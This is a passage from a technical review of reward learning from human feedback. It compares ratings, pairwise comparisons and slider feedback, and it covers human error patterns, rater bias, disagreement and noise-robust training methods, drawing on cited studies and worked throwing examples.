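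STEADY also weights each score. The weight is above 1 if the score lies beyond its own group's average, away from the other group, and below 1 if it lies on the side nearer the other group. On that nearer side, however, the weight rises again as a score approaches the other group. A doubtful score can therefore count for more than a score close to its group's average, which seems to work against the filter's purpose.

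To test the filter, Yu and colleagues used TAMER, the early method that learns from signals of approval. They trained one model on each person's feedback, ran every model ten times on the real robot, and scored the runs with a programmed reward that had a maximum of 14. Models trained on filtered scores averaged 4.2 points more than models trained on "good" and "bad" labels. They also beat models trained on the raw scores minus 5 (by 5.1 points), on scores cut at the midpoint (by 5.0), and on scores cut at the average of the last 20 (by 6.1).

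These differences imply that raw scores did slightly worse than "good" and "bad" labels, so the extra detail in a score helped only after correction. The experiment did not test the simpler correction of subtracting each person's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores, so it is unclear how much of the filter's complexity is needed.

### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

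Even after such a correction, ratings and comparisons may not express the same preferences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, chose the better of two answers to the same instruction or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues then checked whether the order implied by the ratings, where a 5 beats a 4, matched the direct comparisons. The table shows the result for 500 pairs.

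| Order implied by the ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 better | Comparison: answer 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons agree in only 40.6% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, one format gives a tie and the other gives a winner. The two formats give different winners in 14.2% of all pairs. Among pairs where both give a winner, the figure is 34%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Bansal and colleagues also ran the procedure on 42,000 pairs with the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, and found that the formats agreed in 42% of pairs and gave different winners in 8.9%.

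Given how often each format produces each answer, the two would agree on 33% of the human pairs by chance. The actual rate is barely better. Cohen's kappa is about 0.11, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

People who use the same format also disagree, so disagreement between ratings and comparisons does not show that the two formats measure different things. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie. Under the same scoring, ratings and comparisons have about 63% agreement. The match is only approximate, because the two figures may not rest on the same number of judgements per pair. Still, the similar figures suggest that ordinary disagreement between judges could account for most of the apparent conflict between formats.

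Agreement also depends on how close the two items are in quality. Bansal and colleagues found that the answers in the contradictory pairs were closer in quality, and that people's comparisons of them varied more. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captions fitted its image better. On average, two people agreed on 95% of pairs (kappa 0.85), and the majority always matched the reference ratings. But many of those pairs were far apart in quality, such as an item rated 1 against a much better one. High agreement may therefore be due to easy pairs as much as to a good format.

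### Whether each format rewards different qualities

If ratings and comparisons did differ systematically, a reward model would learn different preferences from each. Bansal and colleagues hold that people rate dense answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare. Their evidence is annotators' explanations of a few judgements, and one of the published examples contradicts this. In that example, annotators who compared the answers preferred the second for its density and found the first dull, while those who rated them marked the second down for being dense and not following the instructions.

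Bansal and colleagues found no clear effect of an answer's length or number of distinct words on either ratings or comparisons. The claim that people favour dense answers when rating and accurate answers when comparing is therefore a hypothesis based on a handful of cases.

People rated about 80% of answers above the scale's midpoint of 4 and gave many the maximum of 7. Because so many ratings were clustered at the top, 41% of pairs had equal ratings, but people called only 31% of pairs equal when they saw the two answers together.

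### The winner depends on who asks, and how

Bansal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. People had supplied too few judgements for training, so the feedback came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best. People then judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

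When people compared the answers directly, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by the reward model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model did better, gaining 5.0 percentage points over a random answer, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

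The switch could be due to chance, because the second gap is only 0.7 points. If each instruction counts once, chance alone moves a win rate on 553 instructions by about 2 points. So the comparison-trained model had a clear lead under one test and none under the other. The same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, and again when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons before training. This last check suggests that the difference comes from the judgements themselves, not the training formula. A developer who collects comparisons, trains on them and tests with them may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

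### Why comparisons made from ratings may train worse

An existing set of ratings can be converted into comparisons, as Bansal and colleagues did. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried this in early experiments for *HelpSteer2-Preference* and called the results "comparatively lackluster", but gave no figures. Their main experiments used direct preferences, which annotators had given alongside the ratings. Each annotator saw two responses to a prompt, rated both on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, and then chose which was better and by how much. Annotators could not mark two valid responses as equal.

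They attribute the weak results to the fact that people who rate responses one at a time aren't trying to separate them. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable. The converted data then contain no winner for that pair, just as the throws at 4.6 and 5.2 metres become indistinguishable once both are rated "good". Conversion can also add error. If two equally good throws lie near the border between "fair" and "good", a small error in judgement can put them on different sides, and conversion then gives the learner a firm preference that nobody holds.

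In support of their explanation, Wang and colleagues report that annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their method can produce a consistent preference where none exists. Annotators had to choose a side, and the researchers kept the three most similar of the three to five judgements on each pair. If annotators saw no difference and tossed a coin between "slightly better" and "slightly worse", three people would all agree in 25% of pairs. With four people, at least three would agree in 62.5% of pairs, and with five people, at least three would always agree.

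The selection also raises the measured reliability. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.49 for the raw preferences and 0.84 after the researchers kept the three closest judgements and dropped the most disputed pairs.

Across Wang and colleagues' whole data set, preferences and differences in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90, whereas Bansal and colleagues found near-chance agreement in *Peering Through Preferences*. The study designs explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues' annotators saw both responses while rating and stated a preference straight afterwards, so their ratings were already partly comparative, and the averaging removed further noise. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and preferences independently.

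Wang and colleagues also used their matched data to test which format trains the better reward model. On RewardBench, a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The best model trained on preferences alone scored 92.7 when training accounted for the strength of each preference, and 91.5 when it did not. With about 3,000 test items, such scores vary by roughly half a point by chance, so the gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to favour either format. Training on ratings first and preferences afterwards gave 93.7, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the formats contain complementary information.

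### Stars against pairs on a real robot

A tie between ratings and comparisons on a language-model benchmark may not hold when people teach a robot. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, 30 people taught a humanoid robot to play cup-and-ball, either by rating each attempt from one to five stars or by choosing between pairs of attempts. Teaching ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts. The researchers then repeated the experiment with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup, and ran each learning algorithm 30 times on those distances instead of human feedback.

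| | Stars | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| People: attempts until the first catch | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| People: share of attempts caught | 18% | 30% |
| Cameras: attempts until the first catch | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Cameras: share of attempts caught | 25% | 19% |

When people were the teachers, pairwise choice did significantly better than star ratings on both measures. When cameras replaced the people, the algorithm for star ratings caught the ball significantly more often, and the difference in the first catch was not significant. *Interactive Robot Task Learning* therefore attributes the advantage of pairwise choice to the people rather than the algorithm.

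Interviews suggest a reason, since many of the people who gave stars reported changing their standards as the robot improved. At first they gave five stars when the ball came near the rim, but after the first catch they reserved five stars for catches. The number of people who changed in this way is ten in the paper's text but six in its table of interview answers. Nobody in the pairwise group reported changing strategy. People in that group also replayed attempts more often, so they may simply have looked more carefully.

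The camera experiment doesn't prove that shifting standards caused the whole difference. The star algorithm received exact distances from the cameras, but only five possible values from people. Some of its disadvantage with human teachers could come from the coarse scale, and rounding the camera distances to five levels would have shown how much. The star algorithm also waits for ten ratings before it changes anything, whereas the pairwise one adopts the preferred movement at once. The delay may have confused people who expected an immediate reaction.

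### A slider between two attempts

A designer can ask people how much better one attempt is than another, to try to keep the stability of comparisons and recover some of the detail of scores. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, gave people a slider between two robot trajectories. The middle meant no preference, and either end meant a strong preference for the trajectory on that side.

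Their model assumes that people move the slider in proportion to the difference in reward, until the difference reaches a saturation point and the slider reaches its end. In symbols, for trajectories P and Q,

slider position = (reward of P − reward of Q) / (α × δ)

with values above 1 cut to 1 and values below −1 raised to −1. Here δ is the largest reward difference between any two available trajectories, and α is the fraction of δ at which a person goes all the way to the end. A normal error then shifts the position, and the interface rounds it to the nearest step.

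Suppose the quality of a throw is minus its miss in metres and the largest difference between any two throws is 4. A person with an α of 0.5 moves the slider to the end for any difference of 2 or more. The throw at 4.6 metres is 1.6 better than the one at 7.0, so this person puts the slider at 0.8. A more reserved person with an α of 1 puts it at 0.4. Since α isn't known beforehand, the robot estimates it together with the reward. Apart from the clipping at the ends of the slider, the model is an ordered probit on the reward difference with equally spaced thresholds.

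If people make no errors, a choice shows only which of two rewards is higher, while a slider position strictly between the ends gives an equation for the difference. Wilde and colleagues prove that, in that case, slider answers to a given set of questions never leave a larger worst-case error than choices do. But the proof assumes that people move the slider in exact proportion to the difference in reward. If someone moves the slider all the way to one end for a moderate difference, the equation is wrong, though a plain choice would still be right.

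#### Simulated and human results

In a simulated driving task with ten features and 20 questions per run, the learned weights matched the true ones better with the slider than with plain choice. Their cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.77 to 0.86 when the robot chose the most informative questions, and from 0.64 to 0.75 when the questions were random. The driving itself improved less because it was already good. With informative questions, it earned 97% of the achievable reward under plain choice and 100% with the slider.

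Plain choice in this test included the answer "about equal", and the simulation generated each answer by rounding the slider position to −1, 0 or 1. A simulated person with an α of 0.5 in the throwing example would therefore call two throws "about equal" whenever their quality differs by less than a metre. Real people would probably choose a winner at much smaller differences. Choice without the "equal" option did slightly worse still, so the comparison isn't one-sided. However, both results come from simulated people who follow the same model the robot assumes.

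Wilde and colleagues then asked 18 people, and later another 14, to teach a real robot how to serve a drink. Each set of questions had ten pairs of videos. Rewards learned from the slider predicted the person's later answers significantly better than rewards learned from choices. In this main test, the later answers were also slider positions, which may favour the slider. People gave similar marks to the movements the robot learned from each format, with choice slightly ahead for random questions and the slider slightly ahead for informative ones.

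The participants found plain choice slightly but significantly easier than the slider. They did not find the slider significantly more expressive, although the researchers had introduced it for that reason. They may also have used it imprecisely. After pilot trials, the researchers set the standard deviation of the slider error to 0.35, about a sixth of the slider's full length and 3.5 times the value in the simulation. The researchers suggest that their model of how people move the slider may be inaccurate.

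### When comparing beats scoring

These studies leave a designer with a trade-off, since a score can carry more detail but a comparison may contain less error. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which the error per answer was often significantly larger for scores. It also explains why scores are not always better, even though they can be converted into an order and processing data never adds information. The converted order inherits the scores' errors, while a direct comparison is a fresh judgement with an error of its own.

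*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists reasons why comparisons might have less error than scores. Scorers may be harsh or generous, and their standards may change over time, whereas comparisons avoid this calibration problem. The paper then examines how much smaller the error must be for comparisons to give better estimates than the same number of scores.

A simple version of the calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a person gives n answers about d throws of nearly equal quality. The person either scores every throw equally often or compares every pair equally often. Scores have an error with standard deviation σ. In a comparison, each throw produces an impression with an independent error of standard deviation s. With many answers, the variance of the estimated difference between two throws is then

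scoring: 2dσ² / n

comparing: π(d − 1)s² / n

If people could report the perceived difference in metres, the second formula would have 2 in place of π. The two methods would then be almost equally accurate for large d and equal errors. A bare "better" or "worse" preserves only 2/π of that information, the same fraction that a "short" or "long" call preserves for a throw at the goal. Comparing therefore wins when

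s² / σ² < 2d / (π(d − 1))

With two throws, comparing is better than scoring even if its error is up to 13% larger. With five throws, comparing is better only if its error is at least 11% smaller, and with very many throws, only if it is at least 20% smaller.

These conditions are stated per answer, but a designer usually pays for time. In the experiments in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, people gave ratings about 1.6 times as fast as comparisons. At that pace, and with many throws, the error in comparing has to be at least 37% smaller than the error in rating for comparisons to do as well. Comparisons do even worse when the two throws differ greatly in quality, because the outcome is predictable. Other departures from the calculation favour comparing. Real ratings use coarse labels, and raters' harsh or shifting standards add errors that average out more slowly than independent ones.

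The cup-and-ball experiments fit this account. Scoring did better with cameras, which measured distance with little error in either format, while comparing did better with people, whose standards shifted when they gave stars and who had only five labels to choose from. No single format is best for all judges, so a pilot study that measures both kinds of error on the actual task would be more informative than a general rule.

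### Using both formats

Ratings and comparisons also fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. Ratings depend on who gives them, and comparisons don't show whether the responses are good. Wang and colleagues' reward models illustrate the second problem. Their model trained on ratings gives scores mostly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response below a chosen score. Their best model trained on comparisons gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, and each reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

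*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) studies how to choose between asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and asking for a comparison when the aim is to find the best few items. A rating of one item gives information about the others only after comparisons have linked them. Suppose A beat B, C beat D, and then B beat C. The last result suggests that A is better than D, although neither was in that comparison. A thumbs-up for B now also raises the estimate for A, because A beat B.

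Rating one item can change the order of two others. Suppose people have judged A about as good as B, and A's estimated score is slightly higher than C's. A thumbs-down for B lowers B's estimate and, because the two were judged similar, A's as well, so A may fall below C. The most useful question may therefore be about an item that is not a candidate for the best few.

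## Which errors do people make, and what do they do to the learned reward?

Using both formats helps only with errors that the formats don't share. Someone who presses the wrong button, or who prefers a high arc to an accurate landing, will do so in either format. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list many causes of bad answers, including fatigue, distraction, misunderstood instructions and a habit of picking the first or last option shown. They knew of no study that had measured how much fatigue matters in reinforcement learning.

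An error's effect on the learned reward depends more on its pattern than on its cause, especially on whether it varies at random or always goes in the same direction.

| Error | Example from throwing | Effect on the learned reward | Do more answers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | Confusing misses of 0.1 and 0.2 metres | None on average, if the model includes it | Yes |
| Random slip | Pressing the wrong button | Shrinks differences, large ones most | Not with the shrinkage |
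| Personal thresholds | One person's "fair" is another's "good" | A throw's value depends on who rated it | Yes, if many people rate each throw |
| Drift | Standards rise as the robot improves | Early throws look too good | Only if people judge early and late throws together |
| Irrelevant feature | Favouring high arcs | The robot earns reward for height | No |

Perceptual errors become more common as two throws get closer in quality. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models include this pattern, so with enough answers the learner recovers both the order of the throws and how far apart they are in quality.

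### Random slips

A slip is a mistake that is equally likely for easy and hard questions. Suppose a person gives the opposite of the intended answer with probability ε. If the person truly prefers A with probability p, the learner sees A win with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.95 and 10% slips, q is 0.86. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these answers gives a reward difference of log(0.86/0.14) = 1.82 instead of the true log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The table repeats the calculation for other differences.

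| True difference | True preference | Observed with 10% slips | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 2.14 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The better option still wins more often, so the order within each pair stays correct. But the learned rewards of the two options can differ by at most 2.20, and collecting more answers makes the estimate of the shrunken difference more precise without correcting the shrinkage.

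The learner can rank throws in the wrong order when it has to combine comparisons of different pairs. Suppose four throws have true rewards of 0, 3, 6 and 7, and people compare only 7 with 0, 6 with 3, and 3 with 0. The learner puts the best throw 2.2 above the worst. To place the second-best throw, it adds the gaps from the other two comparisons, about 1.8 each, and puts that throw about 3.7 above the worst. It therefore ranks the second-best throw above the best. This doesn't happen if people compare every pair the same number of times.

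If the designer knows the slip rate, the repair is to put it into the model:

P(A preferred to B) = ε + (1 − 2ε)L(r_A − r_B)

Fitting this formula to the observed 0.86 gives L(r_A − r_B) = (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95, which recovers the difference of 2.94. The formula also limits the influence of a single gross mistake. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, an answer that contradicts a predicted difference of 10 adds about 10 to the training loss. With a 10% slip rate, it adds at most 2.3. Christiano and colleagues made a correction of this kind in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of all random answers are right, so this amounts to a slip rate of 5%.

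Assuming the wrong slip rate also distorts the learned reward. From the same 0.86, an assumed rate of 5% gives a difference of 2.20, and a rate of 13% gives 4.29. At 15%, no finite difference fits. A designer can't estimate the rate from answers about one pair, because 0.86 fits both a difference of 1.82 without slips and a difference of 2.94 with them. The designer can measure it by including pairs with an obvious answer, such as a throw that hits the goal and one that lands behind the thrower. Even with the correct rate, the learner needs about four times as many answers to measure the difference of 2.94 as precisely as it could without slips.

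A designer can turn some biases into slips by randomising whatever the bias depends on. Suppose that in 20% of answers a person picks whichever option comes first. If a computer shuffles the order, half of those answers are right by luck, so the slip rate is 10%.

### Personal thresholds

A model of ratings can give each person their own thresholds. Suppose a strict person calls a throw "good" if it seems to miss by less than 0.3 metres, and a lenient person does so if it seems to miss by less than 1 metre. With the usual judging error of 0.5 metres, the strict person calls the throw at 4.6 metres "good" 42% of the time and the lenient one 88% of the time. A learner with separate thresholds can treat "good" from the strict person as stronger evidence that a throw landed close to the target.

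With five labels, each person has four thresholds, which are hard to estimate from a few ratings. Analysts therefore often assume a common scale that each person only shifts, or shifts and stretches. Rater normalisation, which Yu and colleagues did not test, does this by correcting for each person's average and spread. It works if everyone rates a similar mix of attempts, but can introduce errors otherwise. Suppose one person rates throws that miss by 0, 1 and 2 metres, and another rates throws that miss by 2, 3 and 4. If both deduct one point per metre, subtracting each person's average turns both sets of ratings into +1, 0 and −1. A 2-metre miss now scores −1 from the first person and +1 from the second, although both may have used the scale identically.

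John Langford, a program chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, said his team tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah, 2018, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*). Many researchers respond by keeping only each person's ranking of the items. Wang and Shah show that this discards useful information, even if each person can distort the scale in any way that still gives better items higher scores.

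Their simplest case has two items and two reviewers, with one item assigned at random to each. Neither reviewer scores both items, so neither provides a ranking to preserve. Choosing the item with the higher score may be no better than a coin toss. Suppose a strict reviewer would give the better item 4 and the worse one 2, and a lenient reviewer would give them 9 and 8. The better item gets the higher score if the lenient reviewer scores it (9 against 2), but the lower score if the strict reviewer does (4 against 8).

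However, the gap between the scores is larger when the higher score is right (7 against 4). This always holds when a higher score can be wrong, because both reviewers give the better item more. Wang and Shah therefore choose the higher-scored item with probability

(1 + w)/2, where w = gap/(1 + gap)

In the example, this rule is right 94% of the time under one assignment and 10% under the other, for an average of 51.9%. They prove that the rule beats a coin toss for every pair of distorted scales, and that no deterministic rule does.

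The guarantee is remarkable, but the gain over a coin toss is small. In a simulation where items had values between 0 and 1 and one reviewer added a full point, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than a coin toss. When both reviewers scored accurately, it made about 25% fewer, but picking the item with the higher score would have removed every error. The method also assumes careful reviewers, whose scores agree with their own rankings, so Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks.

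They also prove that, in the worst case, averaging fails to beat a coin toss however many reviewers there are, because one reviewer with an enormous bias can outweigh the rest. But if the scale has fixed ends and the reviewers are drawn at random from one population, the averages settle into the right order as the number of reviewers grows.

### Disagreement that is not error

People who make no mistakes may still contradict each other because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input. The most common example is who gave the answer, since developers usually pool everyone's comparisons.

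Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The result holds if people compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each option any reward.

Suppose 60% of people want the ball to land at 5 metres and 40% want it to land at 6.3 metres. Throws A, B and C land at 5, 6 and 7 metres. From best to worst, the larger group ranks the throws A, B, C, and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A.

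| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 m) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.52 m |
| B (6 m) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 m |
| C (7 m) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 1.48 m |

A beats each of the others by majority vote and has the smallest average miss, but B has the highest Borda count. The fitted reward puts B ahead of A by 0.31, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Collecting more answers doesn't change the order, but removing C reverses it, even though nobody ranks C first, because A then wins 60% of the remaining comparisons.

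The larger group could also lie to get its favourite, A, ranked first. If its members claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.50 for C. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward such misreporting.

Pooling is harmless when the hidden context acts like ordinary judging error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks options by their average utility if the deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Otherwise, no method can always recover the average utilities from comparisons alone, because an answer shows which option a person prefers but not how much they care. Their example is a college-advice chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The few students who need the grants care far more, but each of their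 answers counts the same as a wealthy user's.

Ratings can express how much people care, and a model fitted to them by squared error approaches the average rating. But that average reflects how much people care only if everyone uses the scale in the same way, which brings back the problem of personal thresholds.

#### Detecting it

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of values for each response instead of one number. One version follows Thurstone's Case III and gives each response its own mean and standard deviation. A large standard deviation means that comparisons involving the response are hard to predict from its text. The model can also estimate what share of the variation in value the text explains. On a public data set in which people judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness half,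 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both together. But the measure can't distinguish disagreement from carelessness, because both make answers unpredictable. Asking the same person the same question twice would help separate the two.

The researchers then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt. The last two rows come from a second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values.

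| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers harmful answer | Picks more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, using the lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one until the researchers scored each answer by the bottom of its distribution, so the benefit comes from this cautious scoring. These figures measure the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

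#### One annotator per pair

Developers often collect only one judgement on each pair, which hides any disagreement. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular reward model trained on such data. Three annotators estimated, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for questions with one correct answer, but at 0.57 for questions with several valid ones. Part of the drop could arise because opinions on the second kind of question are all fairly evenly split, and a narrow range of values lowers a correlation. But the average error in the predicted share was also larger for these questions, at 0.26 against 0.16.

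As a remedy, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and trained the reward model to separate two answers more widely when the ten judgements agreed. The correlation for questions with several valid answers rose to 0.63. This gain is modest, and it was measured on 106 pairs against three people's guesses about what others would prefer. The remedy also relies on repeated samples from one language model varying as people's judgements do, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed.

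### Standards that move with the learner

People's standards also shift during a session, as they did for the cup-and-ball users and for Yu and colleagues' crowdworkers. Some people become stricter and others more generous, so a fixed correction for time spent rating would improve some people's ratings and worsen others'.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on what the learner did before. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route.

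| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the first step of round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the same step when it followed bad behaviour and punished it otherwise. But the dog whose behaviour hadn't changed got the harshest feedback, so people weren't reporting only the change in behaviour. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, and people may have been annoyed that it ignored their earlier feedback.

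Scoring behaviour relative to recent performance can reverse the order of a learned reward. Suppose a person scores each throw by how much it beats the recent average. When throws miss by 3 metres on average, a 2-metre miss scores +1. When they miss by 0.5 metres on average, a 0.7-metre miss scores −0.2. A learner that pools these scores ranks the 2-metre miss higher, and more scores of the same kind will reinforce that error. Asking people to compare old throws with new ones, or mixing old throws into later rating sessions, provides the missing information about how throws from different periods compare.

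Another remedy is to treat feedback as relative, as MacGlashan and colleagues did in COACH, an algorithm based on an action's *advantage* over the current policy. COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the signal. As the robot adopts a good action, that action's advantage falls to zero, so the person can stop praising it without the robot unlearning it. The researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours.

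They also proved that COACH reaches a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally with advantage feedback, as well as with feedback that reports a reward or whether an action matches the desired policy. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

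### Rewarding the wrong feature

A person who likes high throws may give them better marks without meaning to. Suppose each extra metre of height improves a judgement as much as landing 0.3 metres closer to the goal, but also makes the robot miss by 0.2 metres more. The learned reward then rises by a net 0.1 for each metre of height, so the robot throws as high as it can. With 5 metres of extra height, it misses by an extra metre. Collecting more judgements makes the estimate of the 0.3 more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

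If the reward model's only input is the landing point, as in the approach of Daniel and colleagues, it can't reward height directly. A bias towards high throws then acts as random error, unless high throws tend to land in particular places. If they mostly land long, the learned goal moves outwards. A designer can test for the bias by showing people pairs of throws that land at the same spot but differ in height. An unbiased judge should choose the higher throw about half the time.

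Some biases concern time instead of style. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes a simulated short-sighted judge who multiplies the weight of a step by 0.9 for every step that follows it. The last 10 steps of a 50-step clip then carry 65% of the total weight. This judge would overrate a robot that stumbles early and finishes well.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong answers

Besides the short-sighted judge, Lee and colleagues simulated judges who flip 10% of their answers, choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, declare similar clips equal, or skip pairs in which neither clip is good enough. They tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on walking and robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did poorly with judges who could give wrong answers. Judges who declared ties or skipped pairs did not cause this problem, and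 on the hardest walking task they led to better results than a perfect judge who always chose one clip.

With unlimited answers, slips in 10% of them would mostly preserve the order of the rewards, but a neural network trained on a few hundred answers can memorise the wrong ones. Flipped answers on obvious pairs affect its training most because they contradict its predictions most.

#### Filtering suspect answers

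*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this contradiction to find the mistakes. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer is likely to be wrong if the partly trained model gives it a very low probability. RIME drops answers whose probability falls below a limit that changes during training. If the largest loss among trusted answers was 0.1 in the last update, the basic limit is a probability of about 0.095, which the method lowers early in training. It reverses answers with a probability below 0.001. The filter needs a sensible starting point, so RIME first trains the reward model to favour novel situations.

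The table shows results with 30% of answers flipped. Walker and Quadruped are scored by return, and the two robot-arm tasks by the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | PEBBLE | With label smoothing | Dropping the worst-fitting answers | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 431 | 425 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 125 | 117 | 295 | 301 |
| Button Press | 22.0 | 27.8 | 74.1 | 80.0 |
| Hammer | 8.6 | 4.2 | 37.6 | 58.5 |

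Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. It barely helped, probably because it weakens right and wrong answers alike and still lets gross contradictions dominate the loss. Dropping the answers with the largest losses, up to 30% of the total, achieved much of what RIME did. With five runs per method, this approach and RIME are indistinguishable on Quadruped. The comparison did not include the simplest correction, a fixed slip rate.

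More answers helped RIME, because they make mistakes harder to memorise. With 30% of the answers flipped, doubling the number of answers raised its score from 493 to 741 on Walker and from 38.8% to 80.0% on Button Press. But Button Press then needed 20,000 answers, which would take people about 38 hours at the pace reported in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students without robotics training to teach the one-legged Hopper to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers, but PEBBLE did much worse. The students' errors can't have been random, because 100 answers with random errors at that rate would carry only about 3 bits of information. Most of the contradictions probably came from comparing similar clips or from having a different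 idea of a good backflip.

That second possibility makes filtering risky. RIME's filter treats a minority with unusual but consistent tastes like careless people, and may drop or even reverse the minority's answers. Its simulated tests can't reveal this problem, because every contradiction in them is a mistake.

#### Learning from the winners as a group

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA), avoid relying on individual pairs by putting all the winning clips in one set and all the losing clips in another. A network learns summaries that distinguish the two sets, and the reward for a movement is its similarity to the winners' summary. A few mislabelled clips have little effect on that summary if most winners have something in common.

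Rajaram and colleagues started from data sets of 100 to 500 comparisons. In the human-labelled sets, even the "0%" condition contains some real human error. The table shows scores on Hopper, where the methods learned from recordings of an agent still in training. Preference Transformer fits a Bradley-Terry reward, and DPPO trains a policy without an explicit reward.

| Answers flipped | Preference Transformer | DPPO | SARA |
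|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74 | 69 | 85 |
| 10% | 86 | 71 | 84 |
| 20% | 50 | 69 | 83 |
| 40% | 59 | 33 | 66 |

SARA's scores changed less here when up to 20% of the labels were flipped, but they were not always higher. On recordings that included expert behaviour, DPPO scored 108 and SARA 80 with no labels flipped. With 20% flipped, DPPO scored 29 and SARA 85. Over six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 cases. Rajaram and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0065, but their test treats the 24 cases as independent even though each task appears four times.

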